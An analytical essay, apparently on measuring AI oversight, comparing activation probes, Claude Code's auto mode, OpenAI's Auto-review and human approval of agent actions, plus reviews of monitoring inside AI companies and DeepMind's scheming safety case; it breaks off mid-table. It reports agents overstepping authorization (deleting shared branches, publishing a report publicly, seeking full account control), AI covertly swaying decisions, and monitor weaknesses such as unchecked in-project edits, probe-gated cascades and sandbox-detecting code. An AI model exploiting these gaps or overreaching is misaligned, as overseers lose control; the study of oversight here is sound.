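The comparison closest to the physics experiment is in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025). The researchers gave models harmful requests and tried to predict from the reasoning whether the final response would be safe. The reasoning could be misleading, since a model might note that a request was illegal and then comply anyway. On one benchmark, a linear probe had an F1 score of 69.1 out of 100, while GPT-4.1 nano scored 52.1 from reading the text. F1 penalizes both misses and false alarms. On a smaller set of 60 examples, the probe also beat the full GPT-4.1 and a group of graduate students.

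This is good evidence that activations can contain useful information that is hard to extract from the text. But the researchers labeled each response with an automatic evaluator, and a developer who is willing to wait could run that evaluator on the finished response instead of predicting its label. The probe is valuable mainly because it works early enough to stop a harmful response.

Probes should also be compared with simple baselines. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to detect when a hint or a hidden instruction had changed a model's answer. Reading the activations from the original run improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative, in which the model reprocessed an altered version of the conversation. In tests on four models, the monitors with original activations scored 0.96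 to 0.98. This was far above an untrained monitor's 0.64 to 0.80, but only slightly above the 0.92 to 0.96 scored by measuring how strongly the model preferred its chosen answer over the other one.

### Using both monitors

The evidence on cost is one-sided because people who build probes usually test them against language models, while proposals for expensive monitors that were tested against probes are harder to find. Guan and colleagues say researchers have rarely compared the two in a shared safety setting. According to *ScopeJudge* (2026), there is little open research on the cost and effectiveness of competing designs for classifiers that approve an agent's actions.

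Ratios such as a million to one can exaggerate the savings for a developer, who cares about the total bill. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. Replacing Haiku with a probe can't save more than that added cost, however large the ratio.

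A developer can keep most of the saving and most of the accuracy by letting a probe screen everything and sending only suspicious cases to a language model. If f is the share of harmless requests that the probe passes on, the added cost is approximately:

added cost = cost of probe + f × cost of language-model monitor

If a probe adds 0.1% (the team's illustrative figure), a monitor adds 25% and f = 5%, the total added cost is 0.1% + 0.05 × 25% = 1.35%. Real systems have achieved savings of this size. Anthropic's earlier classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs, and its *Next-Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% for the newer two-stage system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) explains that the first stage is a linear probe. At Google, a probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower measured error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins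 of error overlap.

A language model that reads everything should therefore be compared with this combination, because a probe alone is too weak a baseline. The combination has a weakness that the average scores don't capture. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a harmful request that the probe misses never reaches the larger classifier, so an attacker only has to get past the weaker check. The attackers who supplied the test data didn't know about the probes, so they weren't trying to evade them.

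## Controlled tests of human review

A person who approves an AI agent's actions does the same job as a monitor, so researchers can measure that person's error rates in the same way. People may miss more than an automated check does, so without this measurement, researchers can't assume that human review is the standard the check has to meet.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has now gone through several such tests. It used to ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file, unless the user had turned the prompts off. In 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which an automated check makes most of these decisions. Testers have rated auto mode anywhere from excellent to poor, largely because they chose different cases and compared it with different baselines.

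### The first results for auto mode

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), the agent can read files, and edit files inside the user's project, without any check. Other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), go to a classifier, a language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action.

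The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route, and the user takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses on 52 overeager actions |
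|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

An agent's action is overeager if it is meant to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. In one real case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a shared server. The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more of these actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The 17% miss rate is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

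Anthropic wrote that whether 17% is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". Auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had switched the prompts off, but arguably a step backward for people who carefully approved every action themselves.

Comparing AI oversight with no check doesn't require an experiment, because having no check means missing everything. Comparing it with careful human approval does, and Anthropic had no data for that. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes any action that nobody noticed, so it can't show how often people fail to notice.

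### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic measured human approval a few months later, while preparing to make auto mode the default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous.

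The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gave the number of commands that only one side stopped, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

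The table also shows that a company using auto mode would gain almost nothing by adding reviewers like these testers. If the testers had reviewed every command alongside auto mode, together they would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

Testers also got worse during a session, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. (This 17% is a catch rate, unrelated to the 17% miss rate in March.) The decline may be due to fatigue, but Anthropic did not report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who click through quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, so some of the decline may reflect which testers got that far. Fatigue within a session explains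 only a small part of the difference from auto mode, because testers were more than 70 percentage points behind even at the start.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that if reviewers' attention runs out, asking them to check more can make a system less safe. Suppose one arrangement sends a reviewer every action, and the tired reviewer catches 5% of the dangerous ones. Another sends only the most suspicious tenth of actions, which contains 90% of the dangerous ones, and the fresher reviewer catches 17% of those. The second arrangement stops about 15% of all dangerous actions, which is still very low but three times as many as the first.

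### How far the August result reaches

The testers had little reason to care about the outcome, because they were working on somebody else's invented project and would have lost nothing if its files were deleted. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. But the testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which could have made them more alert than a developer at the end of a long day. It is unclear which effect is larger. Motivated users would have to catch more than six times as many commands as the testers did to match auto mode, which seems unlikely for people clicking through routine prompts.

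The conclusion is much less certain for trained reviewers. The testers stood in for typical users, who are the right baseline for choosing the default setting for millions of ordinary sessions. A bank that has two security engineers examine each change to its payment system needs a different baseline, and nobody in this test worked that way. The August result therefore doesn't overturn what Anthropic wrote in March about careful approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is sensible if careful reviewers catch more than about 89% of dangerous commands, or catch ones the classifier misses, but neither report measured this.

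The test also has no false-alarm rate for either side, and a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Auto mode probably didn't score well by blocking too much, since its false-alarm rate was 0.4% in March, but that figure came from different actions and an earlier version of the classifier. The testers' false-alarm rate was probably low too, since users in ordinary work refuse only about 3% of prompts. To measure false alarms as well as catches, a test needs to include requests known to be harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a test like this, in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about unsafe and legitimate requests.

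The commands were easier to catch than many real ones. The classifier checks for actions unconnected to anything the user asked for, and a clearly dangerous command that appears from nowhere is an obvious example. A real overeager action usually grows out of the task and looks like reasonable problem-solving. Anthropic did not report how many different commands it used. If the testers saw variations on a few, the 89% depends on how the classifier handled those few, and the large number of testers makes the figure look more precise than it is.

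Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, although an outside research vendor recorded the testers' decisions. Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, fully accepted that auto mode beats asking people to approve actions constantly. He noted that it still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of its defenses against attackers. He prefers running agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm. The August test did not include this option, although a company could use it today. Anthropic acknowledged in March that such isolation is safe, but it takes a lot of upkeep and breaks when the agent needs network access.

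### A different result for human approval

Human reviewers did much better in a smaller, preregistered experiment from the same month. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of 34 people relied on approving or refusing an agent's actions as they came up. Each person saw seven prompts for actions that overstepped the task. They approved 40.3% and refused about 60%, more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers refused.

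The two experiments used different actions, so subtracting 60% from auto mode's 89% does not give auto mode's advantage. Seeing seven bad prompts each may also have kept these participants alert, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one among what could be dozens of harmless ones. Bad prompts are rare in real use, so Anthropic's arrangement is more realistic in this respect. Still, the gap shows that "human review" is too vague a baseline unless researchers specify who reviews what and how often something is wrong.

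The experiment also tested an alternative in which users write their own rules in advance about what the agent may do. In the first 94 participants, people with their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that relied on human approval (95% confidence interval about 10 to 40 points). They were also more likely to approve the overreaching actions that still reached them as prompts (66.8%), but this rate is hard to interpret because their rules had already determined which actions they would see.

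### Attackers and the value of the check

Anthropic commissioned another test from a company called Trajectory Labs, on prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, against Claude models and against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

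| | No approval check | Automatic approval check |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

For a customer choosing between the two products, the relevant figures are in the right-hand column, where Claude Code does much better. The figures in the top row show how much auto mode contributes, and there the check had almost nothing left to stop. By that measure OpenAI's check did far more, preventing more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The attacks were new to all the models, but their designers had optimized them against an older Claude model. Attacks designed for the current models might succeed more often and give auto mode a harder test.

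Apollo Research, an AI safety company, compared auto mode with an earlier version. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting. Across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show how either version compares with a person.

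### Ambiguous requests and ideal labels

The least favorable result came from outside Anthropic. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old files or restarting services, and varied how exactly each request named its target. In one example, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people have jobs with very similar names. A fixed rule based on the ticket number, the owner and the environment set which jobs the agent could touch. An action counted as unsafe if it affected anything else.

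The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. In the revised version of the paper, dated 28 April 2026, auto mode missed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (19.8%). Part of the problem was that 93 of the actions, 51 of them unsafe, never reached the classifier. They were edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check because developers can normally review and undo them. For example, when the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it sometimes edited the file listing the jobs instead. The classifier also did badly on the actions it checked, missing 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocking 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%).

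| Test | Unsafe cases | Auto mode's miss rate | Auto mode's false-alarm rate | People's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 overeager actions that someone had noticed | 17% | 0.4%, on separate actions | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues, April | 142 actions on the wrong target, often with a similar name | 81.0% | 19.8% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous planted commands | 11% | Not reported | 86.4% |

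These miss rates can all be correct. A classifier can catch a command that would wipe a server and still miss that one of four similar jobs belongs to a colleague. Ji and colleagues say their figure doesn't contradict the 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. This test also overrepresents projects that keep live job lists in editable files. Anthropic changed the classifier between April and August, so some of the difference between the last two rows may be real improvement.

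The labels in the April test were an ideal comparator. They are useful for finding weaknesses like the unchecked file edits, which a test with planted shell commands could not have found. But no person attempted the same approvals, so the 81% can't show whether a company should go back to asking its users. Users might do worse than the classifier, since the August testers missed an even larger share of much more obvious dangers, or they might do better, since a user who knows which jobs are their own might spot a colleague's job more easily than the classifier, which doesn't see the system's records.

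The only real alternative in the April test was the same agent with no approval check. It completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 42 under auto mode. With one run of each, the gain of four tasks could easily be chance. Across the four kinds of task, each with 32 requests, safe completions rose from 14 to 19 for restarting services, fell from 7 to 6 for deleting old stored files, and stayed the same for the other two. Auto mode looks slightly useful compared with no check, but it would look like a failure to someone who read only the comparison with the ideal.

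Claude Opus labeled each action by a fixed rule, checking it against the list of permitted targets. A human annotator agreed with its labels on 44 of 50 sampled actions. Reversing all six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%, so labeling errors of this kind can't explain the result.

### Reading a command and seeing what it does

Reviewers cannot detect some dangers from a permission prompt alone. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", a common command for removing temporary files. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes, so in one folder it removes temporary files and in another it removes the source code and its entire history. The prompt is identical in both cases, so a human or automated reviewer would need to look elsewhere to tell them apart.

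Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records what happens. A language model reads a short report of the effects and decides whether they fit the user's request. If it blocks the command, the workspace returns to its earlier state. The team compared Caper with auto mode inside Claude Code, using the same agent and the same checker model in both. The checker model came from OpenAI, so the results apply to the design of auto mode and not exactly to the product Anthropic sells.

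On 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper. On 102 tasks that hid the harm inside a tool, the rates were 62.7% and 6.9%. Each of these 102 tasks had a harmless twin with the same request and command, so the experiment could also measure false alarms. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the twins and Caper blocked 2.0%. These results give a better reason to replace auto mode than a comparison with perfect labels would, because somebody could actually use Caper.

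Wu's team designed both Caper and the set of hidden dangers, and that set suits Caper very well. The result on the existing benchmark is smaller and probably more representative. Without any approval check, the same agent caused harm in 19.7% of those tasks. But it ran outside Claude Code, so the approval check may not explain all of the difference from auto mode. Caper also depends on the test run matching the real one. An attacker could write a program that behaves well when it detects the isolated copy, and neither benchmark included such an attacker.

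There was again no human group. The example suggests that showing reviewers what a command would do may improve human review more than asking them to concentrate. Reviewers could receive the same report of the command's effects as the language model, which would make them a fairer comparison for an automated check than people who see only the command.

### Checking an AI system that is usually right

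Approving an agent's commands is one case of judging the output of a system that is usually right. *Confirmation Bias* includes two experiments on this. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually right, and the experimenters had chosen the questions so that it was right on exactly three quarters of them.

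People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. Accepting the model's answer every time would have scored 75%, so the combination did better than unaided people but significantly worse than the model alone. Half the participants first read arguments for both answers, a little like a short debate. This made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but their overall score of 73% was not reliably higher than the 69% for the other half.

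The second experiment gave people much better conditions. The team hired 106 freelancers, paid them $17.50 per question and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each answer online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Participants who saw only the answer and its explanation scored 74%, and those who also received research suggestions from GPT-4 scored 73%. On average, participants were therefore no more accurate than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer without checking it.

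One reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. After doing their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the later group, who received a $15 bonus for most of the questions they got right. Finding support for one claim in an answer seems to have made people trust its conclusion. A reviewer who has seen an agent behave well all morning may likewise trust its next command, though this experiment didn't test that.

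Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied widely, and the best two (90% and 88%) beat all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that working alone is better. Even at the same average accuracy, though, someone who forms an independent opinion could be a more useful overseer, because they may make different mistakes from the AI system and so be more likely to disagree when it is wrong. Similarly, Zhou found that AI judges accepted far fewer wrong answers when they solved the problem first.

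The experiments show that an oversight method has to beat straightforward deference. Recchia's team therefore recommends open consultancy as the baseline, and knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten it with human judges and a modern frontier model. The experiments used simple forms of help and older models, so they don't rule out that assisting human reviewers could work.

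### Better than people, or better than both

The same pattern appears across a much larger set of experiments. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They reported the differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

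Combinations of people and AI systems did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better in each experiment, the people or the AI system (g = −0.23). The combinations beat both when people were better than the AI system (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI system alone when it was better than the people (g = −0.54).

In one of the experiments, for example, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI system 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone, the AI system 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI system. If so, human review is likely to lose its value on a task once the AI system becomes clearly better at it, unless reviewers have some other advantage, such as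 more information.

A company can't use the tougher baseline until it has tested both options to learn which is better, though a modest pilot would usually be enough. The experiments measured performance, mostly on ordinary decisions, and didn't include AI systems that deliberately misled people. A company might also reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy to keep a person able to intervene.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor to the 2024 review, found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements behind the first figure, fewer than 9%, included a result for the AI system alone. The rest can show whether AI helped people, but not whether people helped the AI.

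Studies of "synergy" also use different baselines. Vaccaro and colleagues use the word for combinations that beat both people alone and AI alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) measures it as the improvement over people alone, and finds gains of 16 to 24 percentage points. People gained even on questions that the AI system couldn't solve alone, which suggests that a conversation can produce something neither side would have found. In a second set of data, where people could only accept or reject the AI system's advice, they gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. A permission prompt, which offers a command and two buttons, is much closer to that second arrangement.

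## Records from deployed coding agents and the safety cases that rely on human oversight

Controlled tests measure how often people catch a planted danger, but researchers need companies' usage records to see how people oversee coding agents in their own work. These records describe current practice better than an experiment can. They cover millions of decisions, but nobody knows which of the recorded actions were dangerous, so researchers can calculate hardly any error rates from them.

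### What users of Claude Code approve

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it published figures on how people had been using Claude Code. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports 5% for rules that allow any command, and another 43% for rules that allow anything run through a language such as Python. The second kind is nearly as broad, since a Python program can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

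Current practice is therefore mixed, and much of it involves no human approval. If users who see prompts catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did, and dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, users as a whole would catch about 10%. Standing rules would lower that further.

Anthropic reads the 97% as a sign that many people click without looking, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If most of them are safe, a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Let b be the share of prompts that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous prompts that users refuse, and f the share of harmless prompts that they refuse:

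refusal rate = b × c + (1 − b) × f

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command. Users who catch every dangerous command and refuse 2.9% of the harmless ones would approve 97% of prompts, the same share as users who catch no dangerous commands and refuse 3.0% of the harmless ones. The approval rate alone therefore doesn't show whether users catch dangerous commands.

The comparison with plans is also inconclusive, because people often reject a plan when they want the work done differently, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a request to list some files. The standing rules are better evidence, because someone who lets every Python program run has stopped reviewing them. Such a rule may still be reasonable on a machine with nothing valuable on it.

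Some users who approve every prompt may still oversee the agent by watching its work and stopping it when necessary, which approval rates don't record. The Decoder reported that an earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users gave the agent more freedom. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual, though The Decoder describes the increase as small.

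### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how much harm occurred under each arrangement. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

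Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least severity level 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested. Both arrangements were real alternatives, and the harm happened in people's own projects rather than in a laboratory test.

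But users had chosen their own mode. Those who follow Anthropic's advice to check high-stakes changes themselves use manual approval where a mistake can do the most damage, so manual sessions could contain more serious harm even if manual approval were the better check. Medical researchers have a similar problem when doctors give the strongest drug to the sickest patients, who then do worse than everyone else. The bias could also favor manual approval, if people trusted auto mode with their largest and riskiest jobs.

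The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode:

| | Flagged sessions | Share with serious unrequested harm | Harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 1,000 | 6.3% | 63 |
| Auto mode, flagged equally often | 1,000 | 2.4% | 24 |
| Auto mode, flagged three times as often | 3,000 | 2.4% | 72 |

Auto mode would lose its advantage if the pipeline flagged auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates. Auto mode allows longer sessions, which give the agent more chances to trigger a flag but also let it get more work done. Neither percentage includes harm that the pipeline failed to flag.

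Using a model as the grader could favor auto mode. If the grader wrongly classified a dangerous action as one the user had agreed to, as the classifier often did in its March misses, the action would be left out of the 2.4%. Having people regrade a sample would show how often this happens, but Anthropic didn't report doing so.

The gap is large and agrees with the experiment on paid testers, so it is some evidence that auto mode works better than ordinary clicking. But we can't tell from it how much of the difference auto mode caused. Anthropic controls the default setting, so it could have found out by switching a random half of users to auto mode first and comparing all sessions from the two halves.

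Other figures in the announcement have similar problems. Business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but keen adopters may have been more productive anyway. At Gusto, a payroll software company, the classifier refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check is useful. But neither refusal counts nor approval counts show how many of the decisions were correct.

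Anthropic also describes three actions by its own staff's agents that auto mode stopped. One agent, unable to upload a report to an internal drive, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another was asked for read-only access to billing and tried to get a role with full control of the account. These actions were well worth stopping, but an engineer who saw the prompts might have stopped them too.

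### What OpenAI's Auto-review replaced

OpenAI introduced a similar check for Codex in April 2026. As Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain, Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands. It used to need the user's permission to do anything outside, such as connect to the internet. With Auto-review, a separate AI agent makes that decision. The team illustrates the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI:

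| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the sandbox, so needed no approval | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, 720 of these actions would have interrupted somebody, but only three did with Auto-review. Auto-review approved 99% of the requests it reviewed and Claude Code users approve 97%, but neither rate proves carelessness.

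OpenAI says that Auto-review still catches many of the actions people would want stopped, but doesn't report how many of those actions people stopped before Auto-review replaced them. In the team's tests on artificial cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. That second figure fell to 90.2% when the team included attacks that deleted or tampered with data, mainly because Auto-review allowed cases it classified as not serious enough to block. No human reviewers attempted the same cases, so these figures show only that Auto-review is much better than no check.

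One measurement did use human approvals as the baseline. The team took requests that OpenAI's users had approved in March 2026 and found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. This is a reasonable test of whether the system obstructs users, but it would be misleading as a safety test because it treats every human approval as correct. If a tired user had approved a dangerous command, refusing it would lower Auto-review's score, and a system that approved everything would score 100%.

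Trębacz and colleagues describe users who switched off all restrictions, approved commands they didn't understand, or wrote rules allowing any command that began with "python", and they don't assume that the alternative to auto-review was careful human approval. Auto-review probably does better than that mixture. OpenAI could measure the difference by showing its employees the same artificial cases, scattered among ordinary requests.

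The 9,280 actions inside the sandbox also matter because nobody reviewed them. OpenAI's user guide, *Auto-review*, warns that the system evaluates only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and that broad rules often remove that boundary. Ji and colleagues found a similar gap in Auto mode for edits inside the project. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review isn't a defense against a scheming model, which could do damage inside the sandbox or make a harmful request look innocent.

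### How much people review inside AI companies

Claude Code's users see some of what their agents do, but inside the companies that build these agents, automated monitors read most of the activity and pass very little of it to people. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate in the Apollo Research report *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review.

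They base this on the companies' own reports. OpenAI's imply a share of between 0.001% and 0.01%. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. People review about 50 of them:

50 / 50,000,000 = 0.0001%

The share is half that at the higher total. Even a flagged transcript has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. The calculation doesn't count engineers who check their own agents' work, so it measures only specialist safety review.

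Reading a tiny share of transcripts may be enough. If the filters reliably picked out the 50 worst, reading another million might add little. But according to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has not extensively tested how well its summaries and human reviewers work, and OpenAI has yet to set standards for how reliable its reviewers should be. Noticing a problem also doesn't guarantee a quick response. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

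Human review might also fail when people need it most. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers continued at 50 a week, reading them all would take almost two years. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody outside the companies knows how much.

### Seeding known flaws

Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the whole process by planting known flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, among the agents' ordinary work and counting how many get through. This provides a set of cases that are certainly bad, which usage records lack. The US Transportation Security Administration does something similar when it adds images of fictitious weapons to airport screeners' X-ray displays. Clinical laboratories have to process test samples whose results only the testers know, along with samples from real patients.

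Apollo has already tested auto mode and Auto-review in this way. Pistillo and colleagues say nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind such monitors. Anthropic's paid testers stood in for ordinary users, not for safety staff who investigate flags. Apollo has some interest in recommending the kind of test it runs, but the gap it describes is real.

The miss rate would depend heavily on what counts as a catch. The report proposes counting the flaws that get past both the monitors and the people. If a company plants 200 flaws, monitors might flag 180 of them, while people read only 10 of those flags and recognize 8 as real. If people also find none of the other 20 flaws, the proposed measure gives a miss rate of 10%. If a flaw counts as caught only when a person recognizes it, the miss rate is 96%. The 10% figure is appropriate if monitors can block the flaws themselves,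 but far too low if a flag does nothing until somebody reads it. Companies should therefore report how many flaws remain after each stage.

They should also count how often reviewers flag harmless work. Pistillo and colleagues expect seeded tests to overstate how well reviewers normally do, because reviewers who suspect a test may be unusually alert.

The same method could test the people who approve major decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues suggest giving them deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents and counting how many they overrule. The paper cites a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was covertly favoring. Measuring the agent's influence would require knowing how often people choose the same option without an agent.

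### Google DeepMind's safety case

Some safety cases treat the effectiveness of human oversight as a premise. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm inside the company by scheming, even if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm.
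2. AI systems will face oversight at least as strong.
3. A misaligned model would therefore need the stealth of the most skilled people, along with a basic awareness of its own situation.
4. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed neither ability to the required level.

For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in this argument. They considered the tests informative about the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence of what the model could do in deployment. They also objected that the human-oversight baseline was "asserted, not demonstrated". DeepMind's diagram of the argument lists threat modelling and examples as support for the first step, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. DeepMind's paper doesn't specify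 who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut it down.

The first two steps set the pass mark for the tests. On a hypothetical scale of stealth, the most skilled people might score 90 and the model 40. If causing severe harm requires a score of 90, the model falls well short, but if oversight is so weak that 30 is enough, the same score of 40 means the model is already dangerous.

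The reviewers cite two accidents to show that ordinary oversight can fail. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent millions of orders in 45 minutes, though that loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Because both cases were accidents, they don't show how easily someone could do such damage on purpose and avoid suspicion. They do show that one bad change can pass normal checks without any great skill at deception. That is enough to refute the claim that people under ordinary oversight *cannot* cause severe harm, but it doesn't establish how often they can, which a company would need to know to estimate the risk.

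DeepMind had anticipated much of the criticism. It acknowledged that AI systems may act faster than people, have more opportunities to do harm, and produce more code than reviewers can check, and that economic pressure may weaken oversight. It nevertheless expected the argument to hold in the near future. The safety case may have been exploratory research, where stating an assumption and listing its weaknesses is reasonable, but that isn't enough to justify deployment. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment, and they judged it by the stricter standard such a decision would require. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but it doesn't seem to have published a reply.

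The reviewers recommend that DeepMind provide evidence of how well its own reviewers and monitors perform under realistic attack. A seeded-flaw test could supply that evidence. In DeepMind's own tests of decision sabotage, models swayed people's decisions without being noticed between 35% and 56% of the time.

### What Article 14 requires

In the European Union, human oversight will be a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in hiring, education and credit assessment, but not normally coding agents. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and Gaube and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. The article sets out what overseers must be able to do, but doesn't require anyone to measure how well they do it. The right-hand column below gives examples of things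 a company could measure.

| What Article 14 requires | A measurement that would test it |
|---|---|
| Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits | Share of its typical errors that they recognize |
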